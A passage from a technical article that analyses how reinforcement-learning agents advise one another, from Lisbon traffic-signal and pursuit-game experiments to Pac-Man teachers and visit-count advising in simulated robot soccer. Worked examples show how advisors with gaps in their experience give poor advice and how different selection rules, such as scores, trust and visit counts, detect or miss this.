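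The best reward in the second cycle is 0.6 if traffic is heavy and 0.9 if it is light. The first-cycle entries should therefore be 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 for action 1 and 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 for action 2. But the agent has only the starting value to use instead of 0.6.

| First-cycle action | Correct value | Learned value, start at 0 | Learned value, start at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 (heavy traffic follows) | 1.20 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
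| Action 2 (light traffic follows) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

If the Q-values start at 1, the agent recommends action 1 in the first cycle, although action 2 is better. An advisee that follows this advice reaches heavy traffic in the second cycle. If it asks again and the tie goes to action 1, its total reward is 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95, when it could have been 1.25. Starting the Q-values at zero gives the right recommendation here, but only because the path through heavy traffic happens to be worse. If the first-cycle reward for action 2 were 0.7, its correct value would be 1.15 and action 1 would be better, but the agent would still recommend action 2.

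More practice does not help, because even 500 tries of action 1 in the first cycle would only settle its entry more firmly at 1.40.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, prove that a Q-table learned from a fixed set of records converges to the correct values for a different problem. In that problem, any state-action pair missing from the records ends the run and gives a reward equal to its initial Q-value. The agent whose Q-values start at 1 has thus learned the right policy for an imaginary crossing where heavy traffic ends the run with a reward of 1.

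Fujimoto and colleagues call the gap between these values and the true ones "extrapolation error". Part of it comes from the state-action pair itself and part from the states that follow, so an error in one state can affect the values of earlier states. If a chain of actions is certain to lead to an untested state, an error there is multiplied by the discount at each step back. With Nunes and Oliveira's discounts of 0.6 to 0.8, between 22 and 51 percent of the error would remain three steps earlier.

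Giving some records more weight doesn't remove the error either. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025), which uses the same construction, points out that reweighting cannot recreate pairs that are missing from the data.

When an agent that acts for itself overestimates the value of an action, it will be drawn to that action, see the real reward and correct the entry, as Fujimoto and colleagues note. An advisor does not get this correction, because the advisee takes the action and, in the 2002 protocol, does not report the result.

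### What makes the fault visible

An observer can see the problem in A's table. The heavy-traffic entries still equal their starting value because A has never updated them, and the number of tries recorded beside each is zero.

The count is the more reliable sign, because an entry can equal its starting value for other reasons. Basiri Azad and Boedecker study tasks in which every reward is zero until the agent succeeds. If the table also starts at zero, an action that has failed a thousand times can have the same entry as one the agent has never tried. The algorithm that *ReversedQ* builds on periodically resets some of its tables to their starting values, which erases the difference between tried and untried actions in those tables.

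The opposite error is also possible, because advice can raise the entry for an action the agent has never tried, as in the 2002 protocol. A count avoids this error if the program increases it only when the agent takes the action.

A count for the state alone can also miss an untried action. If A tried action 1 once in heavy traffic, the state's count is 1 but the count for action 2 is still zero. Even a count for each action can miss a fault in the next state. The distorted entry in the two-cycle example has a count of 500, so an observer must follow the action to the next state and check the counts in that row to find the fault. Nunes and Oliveira's agent stored which states had followed each action, so it had the information for this check.

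Random exploration evens out how often a learner tries each action within a state, but not how often it visits each state. The learners in *Homogenization of Multi-agent Learning Dynamics in Finite-state Markov Games* (2025) usually choose actions based on their Q-table entries, but choose uniformly at random in a fixed share of cases. If this share is 10 percent and there are two actions, each action has at least a 5 percent chance of being chosen on every visit. The chance that a particular action is still untried is then at most 8 percent after 50 visits to a state, but it is 100 percent in a state the learner has never visited.

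Rashid and colleagues use the count to separate optimism from evidence. They leave the entries at zero and add a bonus whenever the agent chooses an action or looks up the value of a next state:

Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C / (N(s, a) + 1)^M

Here N(s, a) is the number of tries, C sets the size of the bonus and M sets how fast it shrinks. With C = 1 and M = 1, an untried action gets a bonus of 1. If A has tried action 1 once in heavy traffic, the row becomes (0.05 + 0.5, 0 + 1), or (0.55, 1). The optimistic start gives the same numbers, but here the program can still separate the 0.05 that comes from experience from the bonus.

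The bonus suits a learning agent because it favours actions the agent has rarely tried. An advisor would instead need to subtract a penalty for low counts. That still would not help with A's original row, because two untried actions would lose the same amount and remain tied. A can avoid giving baseless advice there only if it can decline to answer, as some later advisors can after checking their visit counts.

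### When different traffic has the same count

A visit count can mislead if the state leaves out something important. The simpler state in the 2002 experiment holds only the four lanes' shares of the traffic, so one car in each lane and 50 cars in each lane (a lane could hold 60) both give four shares of 0.25. This is an inference from the paper's formula. Nunes and Oliveira do not discuss the case, and say only that scaling the inputs was necessary "even at the cost of loss of information".

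Rounding to tenths does not separate the two cases. Six states are equally close to four shares of 0.25, each with two shares of 0.3 and two of 0.2. The paper does not mention how the program chose among them, but a fixed rule for breaking ties would put 4 cars and 200 cars in the same row.

Suppose A and B now record light and heavy traffic as a single state. A has still met only light traffic, so its one row is (0.9, 0.8), with 900 tries of action 1 and 100 of action 2. When B asks for advice in heavy traffic, A recommends action 1 and B earns 0.1. The harm is the same as before, but A's table no longer has an untouched entry or a zero count from which to detect it.

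Wider experience helps only partly. If an agent has tried both actions in both kinds of traffic, its entries become averages, 0.9 − 0.8h for action 1 and 0.8 − 0.2h for action 2. At h = 0.5 they are 0.5 and 0.7, so the agent always takes action 2 and earns 0.70, compared with 0.75 if it could tell the two conditions apart. Its advice also fits only its own mix of traffic, and an advisee with constant light traffic would lose 0.1 per cycle by following it.

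*Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2011) describes a similar case in which two different states give the same sensor reading, "blue". Q-learning averages their rewards and so misses an action that gives a very high reward in one of them. An evolutionary algorithm, which scores whole policies, does better because it finds policies that enter the good blue state and avoid the bad one. However, an agent with such a policy would be a risky advisor, because it would have a high score and plenty of experience with "blue" but none with the bad state, where an advisee might well be.

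*Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) describes a test for this kind of confusion. For each recorded state and action, the program collects the differences between the current entry and the new evidence. In a system without randomness, these differences should all be zero once learning is complete. If their variance exceeds a threshold, the program flags the state as probably covering several real conditions.

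In the example with h = 0.5, an agent that has experienced both kinds of traffic would find differences of +0.4 and −0.4 for action 1, which give a variance of 0.16. But A has received 0.9 every time it took action 1, so its variance is zero and the test detects nothing. An agent can therefore use the test to detect a confused state only if it has already experienced the different conditions that the state combines. If cars arrived at random, chance would also produce some variance, making the threshold hard to set.

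Nunes and Oliveira's larger version of the state adds the age of the car nearest the light in each lane. This would usually distinguish a jam of 200 cars, where the front cars have probably waited through a red light, from 4 cars that have just arrived. The jam would then have its own row, and a count of zero there would again show that A has no experience with it.

The separation is incomplete, though. A single car that has waited through a red light can be as old as the car at the front of a queue of 60. The program also capped ages at three to ten times the normal travel time to the crossing, so all jams beyond that point look the same. To keep the table small, Nunes and Oliveira recorded ages only in steps of a quarter of the maximum, and traffic shares more coarsely than before.

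More recent traffic controllers can have a similar limitation. *Generalized Phase Pressure Control Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Liao, Mei and colleagues, 2025) criticises states based on "pressure", the difference between the queues before and after a crossing, because they leave out the absolute amount of traffic. If 5 cars are waiting to enter a crossing and 2 are queuing on the road beyond it, the pressure is 3. It is also 3 with 45 cars before the crossing and 42 beyond it, although the road beyond then has almost no room for more cars.

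Liao and colleagues count only the waiting cars close enough to cross before the next signal change. If 10 cars are that close in the crowded case, the pressure there becomes 10 − 42 = −32, while in the quiet case it remains 3. But the new measure is still a difference, so 3 cars within reach and 3 beyond the crossing give the same value as 10 and 10.

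## Choosing an advisor: Lisbon traffic, Pac-Man and a grid world

In the worked example, B asks A for advice because A has the best score. B could instead ask every candidate what reward it expects in heavy traffic, follow the one that predicts the highest reward, and later compare the prediction with the result. Oliveira and Nunes built the 2005 version of their system on this idea. In earlier experiments, they had found that the agent with the best performance was not always the best advisor. The most common reason was that the same action in the same state had different effects at the two agents' locations.

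### What an advisor announces

In the new system, every agent records its experience from its current, previous and best epochs. It also notes the epoch in which it saved the parameters it uses to give advice. When an advisee asks about a state, the advisor can search these records for a similar case and report how similar it was and what reward followed.

This is the comparison of experience that a score cannot provide, but the rule for choosing an advisor uses only part of it. For a given state, the advisee picks the agent with the highest value of

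trust × announced reward × role factor

The advisor announces the reward it expects in that state, based on the epoch in which it saved its advice parameters. The role factor is 1 for agents with the same team role as the advisee and 0.7 for all others. The product does not include how similar the recorded case is to the current state, so an advisor with only a distant match can compete on equal terms with one that has been in exactly this state. The record also comes from a single high-scoring epoch, which, as in 2002, was probably an easy one.

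An earlier version of the role factor did compare experience. Each agent sorted the states it had met into classes, and the role factor measured how closely two agents' classes matched. Oliveira and Nunes found this reasonably accurate but dropped it because it took too much computing time. Nunes's doctoral thesis, *Learning From Multiple Sources in Heterogeneous Groups of Agents* (2005), adds that it worked no better than numbering the agents in each team and letting them ask only agents with the same number. It would also have been a crude test for ill advice, because two agents can share nearly all the states they meet often even if one of them has never seen a traffic jam.

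### Learning stages and self-confidence

How often an agent asks for advice depends on its learning stage:

- **Exploration:** The agent learns alone until its performance levels off.
- **Novice:** Its performance is far below that of the best agent. It asks before every action of an epoch and keeps the same advisor for a long time.
- **Stable:** It has nearly caught up with its advisor. It asks only when its next action is unclear or another agent announces a higher reward for the state, and it can choose a different advisor each time.
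- **Expert:** It is among the best in its role. It mostly explores alone and asks only when the advice looks much better than its own choice.

In the traffic experiment, a stable agent checks whether the announced reward is higher than the reward it expects. An expert makes the same comparison after multiplying the announced reward by 0.9. If both expect 0.6 in heavy traffic, an announced reward of 0.65 is high enough for the stable agent but not for the expert, which needs more than about 0.67.

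A novice needs an advisor for a whole epoch, so it uses the average reward of the advisor's advice instead of the reward announced for one state. This average starts as the advisor's score in the epoch when it saved its parameters, then changes with the rewards its advisees receive. In 2002, an advisor kept its best score no matter how badly its advisees did.

Self-confidence is a number that an agent multiplies by slightly more than 1 when it does well compared with the others, and by slightly less than 1 when it does badly. An agent needs a certain level of self-confidence to change stage, so one lucky epoch is not enough. However, an agent with light traffic for the whole run may do well in every epoch and keep gaining self-confidence.

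### A trust update that rewards broken promises

At the end of each epoch, the advisee updates its trust in an advisor. Oliveira and Nunes print the update as

trust ← α · trust + (1 − α) · average of (announced reward / received reward)

The average covers all the advised actions in the epoch. If an advisor predicts 0.9 for an action and the action yields 0.9, it contributes a ratio of 1. If the action yields only 0.1, the ratio is 9, which raises trust in the advisor. Trust falls when the advisor predicts less than the action yields.

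Adding a third agent, C, to the worked example shows the effect on the choice of advisor. C has been in both kinds of traffic and always recommends action 2. It correctly announces a reward of 0.8 for light traffic and 0.6 for heavy traffic. A has no record of heavy traffic, so we assume it announces 0.9, the reward in its nearest recorded case. B therefore asks A about heavy traffic and receives a reward of 0.1. The table compares what happens after one epoch of heavy traffic with the printed ratio and with its inverse, if trust starts at 1 and α is 0.5.

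| | Announced / received (as printed) | Received / announced |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio for A | 9 | 0.11 |
| B's new trust in A | 5.0 | 0.56 |
| Trust in A × announced 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.50 |
| Trust in C × announced 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B's next advisor | A | C |

Nunes's thesis shows that the inverse ratio was the intended one. Its text defines trust as the reward the advisee achieves divided by the reward the advisor claims. Nunes also explains that trust multiplied by the announced reward should estimate what the advisee will get, which works only with the inverse ratio (0.11 × 0.9 is about 0.1). Yet the formula in the thesis again has the announced reward on top.

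The thesis formula has a second inconsistency. Nunes sets α to the share of the advisor's choices that the advisee reproduces, up to a limit of 0.7, so that trust will not change drastically when the advisee copies the advisor badly. But α multiplies the old trust, so copying badly makes trust change more. If the advisee reproduces only 10 percent of the choices, 90 percent of the new trust comes from the latest epoch.

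The printed formulas do not show which ratio the program computed. If the program used the printed ratio, the traffic results come from a system in which broken promises increased trust.

The 2005 chapter describes a pursuit game with a different trust rule, which did not use announced rewards. If an epoch with advice went better than the advisee's own running average, the advisee multiplied its trust in the advisor by slightly more than 1, and otherwise by slightly less. After a successful epoch with a single advisor, an agent also recommended the advisor's partner to its own partner, which then raised its trust in the recommended agent as if it had tried that agent's advice, even if it never had.

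### Learning before acting or imitating first

The harm from a bad answer also depends on how the advisee uses it. In the pursuit game, agents learned from advice before they acted. A Q-learning agent raised its value for the advised action and lowered its values for all other actions by a smaller amount. With two actions, the increase was about twice the decrease.

Suppose B's entries for heavy traffic are already correct, at 0.1 for action 1 and 0.6 for action 2. The bonus is 0.2, the deduction is 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.5. A recommends action 1 every time.

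| Piece of advice | Entries after advice | Action B takes | Entries after reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.30, 0.50) | 2 | (0.30, 0.55) |
| 2 | (0.50, 0.45) | 1 | (0.30, 0.45) |
| 3 | (0.50, 0.35) | 1 | (0.30, 0.35) |
| 4 | (0.50, 0.25) | 1 | (0.30, 0.25) |

After four pieces of advice, the wrong action has the highest value in B's own table. The entry for action 2 has fallen from 0.60 to 0.25, although B tried this action once during this period and got the full reward of 0.6.

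Nunes later replaced the fixed bonus because it could quickly stop an agent's choices from changing. In the thesis, advice raises the advised action's entry to about the level of the best entry in the row and leaves the others unchanged. After one bad result, the agent usually returns to its earlier choice.

In the traffic experiment, agents imitated first, taking the advised action and learning from the reward that followed. If B does this, it gets 0.1 and its entries stay at 0.1 and 0.6. It loses 0.5 of reward in that cycle but learns nothing false. An agent with an evolutionary algorithm trains its network on the advised action only if the reward is close to what it expected or higher.

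Nunes points out that imitation also lets an agent attribute the result to the advisor, because the agent takes the advised action. An agent that learns from the advice first may take a different one. The thesis suggests imitating an advisor for a while to find out how good it is, though Nunes did not do this in the experiments.

The trust update compares only the announced reward with the received reward, so it misses harm that comes later, such as a growing queue on the other road. Q-learning can account for the queue through the value of the next state.

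### Results in the pursuit game and in Lisbon traffic

In the pursuit game, two agents chase a prey on a grid whose opposite edges connect. Oliveira and Nunes compared Q-learning agents with agents that use evolutionary algorithms, first when they learned alone and then when they exchanged advice in a mixed group. They ran 11 trials of 9,000 epochs in each set-up.

On a 10-by-10 grid, the evolutionary agents were weaker than the Q-learning agents. Advice raised their best team's score by 29 percent, from 0.316 to 0.406, while the best Q-learning team's score stayed at 0.402. On a 20-by-20 grid, the Q-learning agents were weaker, and advice raised their best team's score by 15 percent, from 0.200 to 0.230. The best evolutionary team's score fell slightly, from 0.233 to 0.229.

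The traffic experiment used car counts that Lisbon's traffic department had collected on busy avenues over 15 days in June 2002. Each epoch simulated one hour between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. on a working day, starting with empty roads. Every 20 seconds, an agent chose which pair of lanes got a green light, so it made 180 decisions per epoch. The state now included how full each lane was, so 4 waiting cars and 200 waiting cars gave different states. The Q-learning agents used neural networks instead of tables.

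The table shows average rewards in tests after training, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Crossings per location | Learner | Alone | With advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Q-learning | 0.381 (0.004) | 0.387 (0.006) |
| One | Evolutionary | 0.311 (0.051) | 0.368 (0.015) |
| Two | Q-learning | 0.306 (0.008) | 0.301 (0.013) |
| Two | Evolutionary | 0.228 (0.070) | 0.246 (0.032) |

The weaker agents again gained most, and their results varied less. But at two connected crossings, the best evolutionary agent scored 0.33 alone and 0.30 with advice. Oliveira and Nunes conclude that advice can lead the best learners too early to a solution that no small change improves, which stops them from finding a better one. This loss of exploration could also contribute to ill advice, because agents that copy one advisor may visit the same states as that advisor and end up with the same gaps in their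 experience.

When an agent in the simulation made too many mistakes, cars could get stuck at one crossing for so long that the agent at the next crossing had no traffic to learn from.

### Did trust help?

The traffic results cannot separate the effects of trust, learning stages and roles, because Oliveira and Nunes compared agents that used the whole system with agents that received no advice.

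Nunes's thesis does test trust separately, in a pursuit game on a 15-by-15 grid. The experiment adds a third learner that evolves small programs. The agents collected examples from several advisors and later learned from those examples. The table gives the agents' average final rewards.

| Learner | Alone | Advice without trust | Advice with trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary algorithm | 0.058 | 0.077 | 0.076 |
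| Evolved programs | 0.067 | 0.072 | 0.066 |
| Q-learning | 0.016 | 0.077 | 0.075 |

Trust did not raise the reward of any learner. The differences are no larger than the standard deviations, which are between 0.005 and 0.008 for the advised agents. Nunes reports "very poor results" for trust in another set of trials, where agents asked about specific states.

Judging from the logs, this happened because one agent in a team often started to follow an advisor before its partner did. Their strategies no longer matched, so their reward fell and the first agent lost trust in its advisor. By the time the partner started to follow advice, the first agent had switched to another advisor. The advice might have worked if both agents had kept to it.

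A fall in reward can thus come from a bad advisor or from good advice that needs time, and this trust rule treats the two alike. The test also probably gave the rule few differences between advisors to detect, because all the agents played the same game from random starting positions, with no restriction on which parts of it they could experience.

In their July 2005 slides, *Learning From Multiple Sources*, Nunes and Oliveira (2005) report that most additions, including trust and learning stages, made no significant difference. With the comment "confusion!", they list combining advice from several sources, one of their 2002 remedies, among the dead ends.

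### Pac-Man: the best player is not always the best teacher

An agent with a high score and broad experience can still be a poor advisor. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) studied this with Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player collects food in a maze and avoids four ghosts. A player that moves at random scores about 250 points, and a perfect game is worth 5,600.

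They trained six teachers for 1,000 games each. Five used Q-learning and differed only in their discount. The sixth used R-learning, which has no discount and values an action by how much more reward it leads to than the agent's long-run average. Each teacher then played 500 games alone.

Next, the teachers advised new students, which had the same five discounts. A teacher recommended an action every fourth step until it had given 1,000 pieces of advice, and the student always followed it. Each pair of teacher and student completed 30 trials.

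To measure how steady a teacher's own play was, Fachantidis and colleagues used the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of its scores divided by their average.

| Teacher | Average score alone | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, discount 0.9 | 3,634 | 1,190 | 0.33 |
| Q-learning, discount 0.05 | 2,754 | 1,133 | 0.41 |
| Q-learning, discount 0.2 | 2,668 | 1,254 | 0.47 |
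| Q-learning, discount 0.999 | 2,608 | 730 | 0.28 |
| Q-learning, discount 0.6 | 2,585 | 1,241 | 0.48 |
| R-learning | 2,493 | 698 | 0.28 |

(The paper prints 0.44 for the second teacher, but its own average and standard deviation give 0.41.)

The two most helpful teachers were the R-learner and the Q-learner with a discount of 0.999, which had the lowest coefficients of variation. The R-learner had the worst score, yet it improved students with every discount. The top scorer earned 46 percent more points than the R-learner but was not the best teacher. A teacher with a discount of 0.2 significantly lowered the scores of students with the same discount.

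Fachantidis and colleagues explain that a teacher's Q-values are valid only if the student keeps following the teacher's policy afterwards. A student that gets advice only every fourth step does not do this. For example, a teacher might send the student past a ghost towards a power pellet, which makes ghosts edible, but the student might turn back before reaching the pellet. Such advice can be bad even in a state the teacher knows well.

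The evidence for the coefficient of variation is weaker than the table suggests. In a second experiment, Fachantidis and colleagues trained 30 Q-learning teachers with identical settings, so their policies differed only by chance. The rank correlation between a teacher's coefficient of variation and its student's score was −0.3, which was statistically significant. The correlation between the teacher's own score and the student's score was 0.3, just short of significance. The significance threshold for 30 teachers is about 0.31, so the two measures predicted teaching success about equally well, but only weakly.

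Steady rewards can be misleading when a teacher has a gap in its experience. A earns 0.9 in every cycle of light traffic, so its coefficient of variation is zero. If C spends a fifth of its time in heavy traffic, it averages 0.76 with a standard deviation of 0.08, a coefficient of about 0.11. An advisee that looked for the steadiest advisor would choose A because A has never been in difficult traffic. The comparison was fairer in Pac-Man, where all the teachers had played the same game against the same ghosts.

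The same paper introduces Q-Teaching, in which a teacher learns when to give advice. Fachantidis and colleagues note that a teacher may stay silent because it lacks knowledge of a state. In one version, the teacher's reward for giving advice is the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values in that state. A's untouched row has no gap, so A would gain nothing by advising. But if A had tried the bad action once, its row would be (0.05, 0), and it would earn a small reward for recommending that action.

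### A grid world: choosing by cumulative reward

Mesto and Cruz (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, let a Q-learning student choose among five Q-learning teachers on a 10-by-10 grid. All the teachers had learned to reach the same corner, but with different rewards:

| Teacher | Reward at the goal | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | 100 | −0.1 |
| T1 | 10 | −0.01 |
| T2 | 10 | −0.1 |
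| T3 | 10 | −1 |
| T4 | 5 | −0.05 |

The student always chose the teacher with the highest cumulative reward so far. Over 1,250 runs, it chose T4, the teacher with the lowest goal reward, 93.16 percent of the time and T0 only 1.49 percent of the time. Mesto and Cruz interpret this as a preference for cautious, consistent advice. They explain that students often fail early, when a small step penalty keeps a teacher's total high, and that the early leader then stays ahead.

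This explanation does not fit T1, which has a smaller step penalty and a higher goal reward than T4. If each total uses the teacher's own rewards, T1 loses 1 point in a failed attempt of 100 steps and T4 loses 5. A direct route of 18 steps earns T1 about 9.8 points and T4 about 4.2. T1 should therefore be ahead of T4 in both cases. If the totals use the student's own rewards, the differences in the table are not part of them.

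T4's advice may not have been more cautious either. Both of T4's rewards are half of T2's, and halving every reward does not change which action is best. If we ignore the penalty for running out of time, all five teachers should learn to take a shortest route.

The preference may instead come from how the teachers trained. They started from different squares and took random actions at different rates, from 10 to 30 percent. If Mesto and Cruz list these rates in the same order as the teachers, T4 explored most and may have known more of the grid. Mesto and Cruz did not test this. If they trained each teacher only once, chance differences from that training could also have affected all 1,250 runs.

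Cumulative reward is also a weak selection rule because the total is not divided by the number of times the student has used a teacher. A teacher that earned 1 point on each of 100 occasions beats one that earned 9 points on its only occasion. When all rewards are positive, as at the crossing, the first advisor that B tries stays ahead permanently.

### How much bad advice can a student take?

In a separate experiment, Mesto and Cruz gave all the teachers the same rewards but trained each one for a different goal, either one of the four corners or the centre. The student's goal moved every ten episodes, and the student consulted the teacher that had trained for the goal nearest to its own, regardless of that teacher's score.

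Mesto and Cruz varied how often a teacher was available and how often its advice was right, both from 20 to 100 percent. Without a teacher, the student averaged −15.83 and reached the goal in 18.1 percent of episodes. With a teacher that was always available and always right, it averaged 9.23 and succeeded in 85 percent. When availability and accuracy were both 60 percent, it averaged 0.45 and succeeded in 52.3 percent. They identify 60 percent availability and 60 percent accuracy as the thresholds below which the method fails.

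The wrong advice was deliberate. When a teacher was supposed to be wrong, it gave the action with the lowest value in its own Q-table. This shows what bad advice does to a student that always follows it, but it differs from ill advice in ways that matter here:

- A teacher had to know a state well to pick its worst action. An inexperienced advisor is guessing and may happen to be right.
- The errors fell at random, so a student that got wrong advice in a state would probably get right advice on a later visit. A gives the same wrong answer every time.
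- The errors were equally likely in every state. An inexperienced advisor's errors are concentrated in the conditions it has missed.

The threshold therefore does not mean that an advisor with 90 percent accuracy is safe. If traffic is heavy 10 percent of the time, an advisor that is always right in light traffic and always wrong in heavy traffic has 90 percent accuracy.

### Finding a gap in one condition

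The table compares these rules on the worked example by counting the bad decisions B makes in heavy traffic before it stops asking A about heavy traffic. Suppose B asks for advice in every cycle, follows it, and makes 180 decisions per epoch, as in the Lisbon experiment. As before, trust starts at 1 and α is 0.5.

| Selection rule | Traffic heavy 10% of the time | Traffic heavy 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
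| Highest score, as in 2002 | Never stops | Never stops |
| Lowest coefficient of variation | Never stops | Never stops |
| Highest cumulative reward, if B asks A first | Never stops | Never stops |
| Trust with announced / received | Never stops | Never stops |
| Trust with received / announced | Never stops | 108 |
| The same, with separate trust for heavy traffic | 18 | 36 |
| Matching the advisor's training conditions | 0 | 0 |

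Trust with the intended ratio fails at 10 percent because it is a single number for all situations. A keeps its promises in light traffic, so B's trust in A settles at 0.91. A's promise of 0.9 for heavy traffic therefore still counts as 0.82, well above C's 0.6.

At 20 percent, B's trust in A falls far enough after two epochs that B asks C about light traffic, even though A's advice there is better. B still asks A about heavy traffic, so all the advice it gets from A in the third epoch is bad. Its trust in A drops to 0.49 and it stops asking A, which ends the bad advice but also means losing the good advice about light traffic.

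Keeping separate trust for each condition solves both problems, and Nunes and Oliveira had hoped for something like it in 2002. Nunes's thesis lists evaluating advisors by situation in an appendix on abandoned tracks and unsolved problems. It is hard to decide what counts as a situation. If B keeps separate trust for every state and heavy traffic covers 50 states, B has to follow bad advice at least once in each. If B uses broader categories, a single trust value may again combine situations A has experienced with others it hasn't.

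Choosing an advisor whose training conditions match B's situation avoids the harm entirely, but B must recognise its own situation and have a reliable account of what each advisor has experienced. Mesto and Cruz supplied both pieces of information in the grid world. At a crossing, the advisor would have to describe its own experience.

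## Robot soccer: advisors that count their visits before answering

The simplest way for an advisor to disclose a gap in its experience is to stay silent. In *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, da Silva, Glatt and Costa (2017) let any agent ask for advice and any other agent answer, but each potential advisor checks how often it has been in the asker's state before deciding whether to answer. The agents do not broadcast scores.

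Their agents play Half Field Offense, a simulated soccer game in which three attackers try to score against a goalkeeper. The goalkeeper uses the Helios program, which won the RoboCup 2D championship in 2012, while the attackers start with no knowledge. An attacker without the ball can only move automatically to a good position. The attacker with the ball can shoot, dribble, or pass to the nearer or the farther teammate. All three attackers get a reward of 1 for a goal and −1 if the goalkeeper catches the ball or the ball leaves the field.

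An attacker requests advice by broadcasting its state, six numbers such as its distance from the goal and the width of the opening in front of it. Each teammate either recommends an action or ignores the request. The attacker follows the majority, though with only two possible advisors any disagreement is a tie. If neither responds, it chooses an action as it normally would.

### The odds of asking and answering

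An agent that has visited state s n(s) times asks for advice there with probability

P_ask(s) = (1 + υ_ask)^(−√n(s))

and answers a question about it with probability

P_give(s) = 1 − (1 + υ_give)^(−Ψ(s))

The two constants υ are set by hand, and Ψ(s) is the agent's confidence as an advisor. Da Silva and colleagues tried two measures of this confidence. AdHocVisit uses only the count, so it suits agents with any learning method:

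Ψ(s) = log₂ n(s)

AdHocTD needs Q-values, because it multiplies the square root of the count by the gap between the best and worst actions:

Ψ(s) = √n(s) · [max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)]

Both versions set υ_ask to 0.5. AdHocVisit uses 0.5 for answering, and AdHocTD uses 1.5. After one visit, the logarithm is 0, so an AdHocVisit agent answers with probability 1 − 1.5⁰ = 0. After 16 visits, the logarithm is 4 and the probability is 1 − 1.5⁻⁴, or about 80 percent.

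| Visits | Asks | Answers (AdHocVisit) | Answers (AdHocTD, gap 0.1) | Answers (AdHocTD, gap 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | undefined | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 67% | 0% | 9% | 37% |
| 4 | 44% | 56% | 17% | 60% |
| 16 | 20% | 80% | 31% | 84% |
| 100 | 2% | 93% | 60% | 99% |

AdHocVisit is undefined at zero visits because zero has no logarithm. The obvious convention is to set the confidence to zero, so that the agent gives no advice. AdHocTD needs no convention because the square root of zero is already zero. The agent gives no advice whatever its initial Q-values are, including the optimistic ones that made A in the worked example look most confident about heavy traffic.

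*An Advising Framework for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2017), a shorter paper by the same three researchers, uses the square root for answering as well. The chance of answering is again zero at zero visits, but with a constant of 0.5 an agent answers a third of the time after a single visit.

Under AdHocTD, A would never answer B's questions about heavy traffic. A has been in light traffic 1,000 times with a gap of 0.1, so it would still answer about 94 percent of questions about light traffic. If it answered all of those, and B followed its own policy in heavy traffic, B would earn 0.9 − 0.3h, as much as when A guessed right in the worked example. B would therefore keep the benefit of A's good advice about light traffic, whereas it lost that benefit when its trust in A fell.

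### Importance advising

The gap in the AdHocTD formula comes from Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, who wanted a teacher to make the best use of a limited amount of advice. In some states of a game, one move wins and another loses, while in others any move will do. They measured the importance of a state as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

and had the teacher give advice only where I(s) reached a threshold. Their teachers had already mastered the task. They point out that an earlier researcher, Clouse, had used the same gap to estimate a learner's confidence, but that it measures importance better when the Q-values are fully learned.

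If the advisor is still learning, the gap mostly reflects which actions it happens to have tried. Da Silva and colleagues set the threshold at 0.01 and the learning rate at 0.1. In a plain Q-table that starts at zero, one goal raises an entry to 0.1, ten times the threshold. One lost ball lowers an entry to −0.1, which creates an equally large gap and makes the untried actions look better. Either way, the advisor starts giving advice after a single try.

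Under importance advising, which uses the same gap as Q-Teaching, A would have no reason to advise on heavy traffic until it had tried an action there. With a row of (0.05, 0), A would recommend the bad action whenever its budget allowed, whereas under AdHocTD it would answer only 4 percent of the time.

### What happened on the field

Da Silva and colleagues trained the attackers for 5,000 episodes and repeated this 50 times for each method. Every 20 episodes, they switched off learning, exploration and advice and had the attackers play 100 test episodes. Each agent could receive advice 1,000 times and give it 1,000 times, enough to guide every step of about ten successful episodes.

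They also tested importance advising with a fixed teacher for each attacker, and a version of Tan's episode sharing with a budget of 1,000 steps. In a second experiment, one of the three attackers had trained beforehand. The table shows the episodes at which each method's share of test episodes with a goal differed significantly from that of attackers without advice.

| Method | All attackers untrained | One attacker pre-trained |
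|---|---|---|
| AdHocTD | Better from 1,400 to the end | Better from about 1,300 |
| AdHocVisit | Better from 1,400 to 1,900 and after 4,000 | Worse from 100 to 400, better after 1,750 |
| Importance advising | Worse from about 100 to 750 | Worse from 120 to about 650 |
| Episode sharing | Better from 600 to 800 | Better from about 350 to 550, 2,600 to 3,000 and 4,950 to 5,000 |

When all attackers were untrained, importance advising used its whole budget in the episodes where it did harm. Episode sharing ran out of budget after 80 episodes. AdHocTD used less than 40 percent of its budget, and AdHocVisit also had some left at the end. In the shorter paper, the visit-based method improved final performance by roughly 6 percent.

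Importance advising remained unsafe with a pre-trained attacker on the team because the two untrained attackers still gave misleading advice. AdHocVisit's results between episodes 100 and 400 show that visit counts did not prevent all early harm either. An untrained attacker could visit a common state 16 times long before it had a good policy there.

In another variant, the asker also announced the action it intended to take, so that an advisor that agreed could save its budget. Both visit-based methods performed as well as before and used less of their budgets. Importance advising did worse, because its budget lasted longer and the attackers received more misleading advice. After 2,700 episodes, the attackers scored significantly less often than when askers did not announce their actions.

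The differences over the shortest periods in the table could be due to chance. Testing every 20 episodes gives 250 comparisons per method, and at the 95 percent level about 12 of them would look significant by chance. Episode sharing's advantage between 4,950 and 5,000 is based on three tests. AdHocTD's advantage over the last 3,600 episodes is much less likely to be due to chance.

The experiment does not measure how much bad advice the agents avoided giving by staying silent about states they had not visited. All attackers used the same half of the field and started from random positions, so nothing kept any one attacker away from a whole class of situations. Da Silva and colleagues also did not run a version in which agents could give advice about states they had never visited. Importance advising differs from their method in other ways, such as using fixed teachers, so comparing the two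 would not isolate the effect of staying silent.

### Many visits, little knowledge

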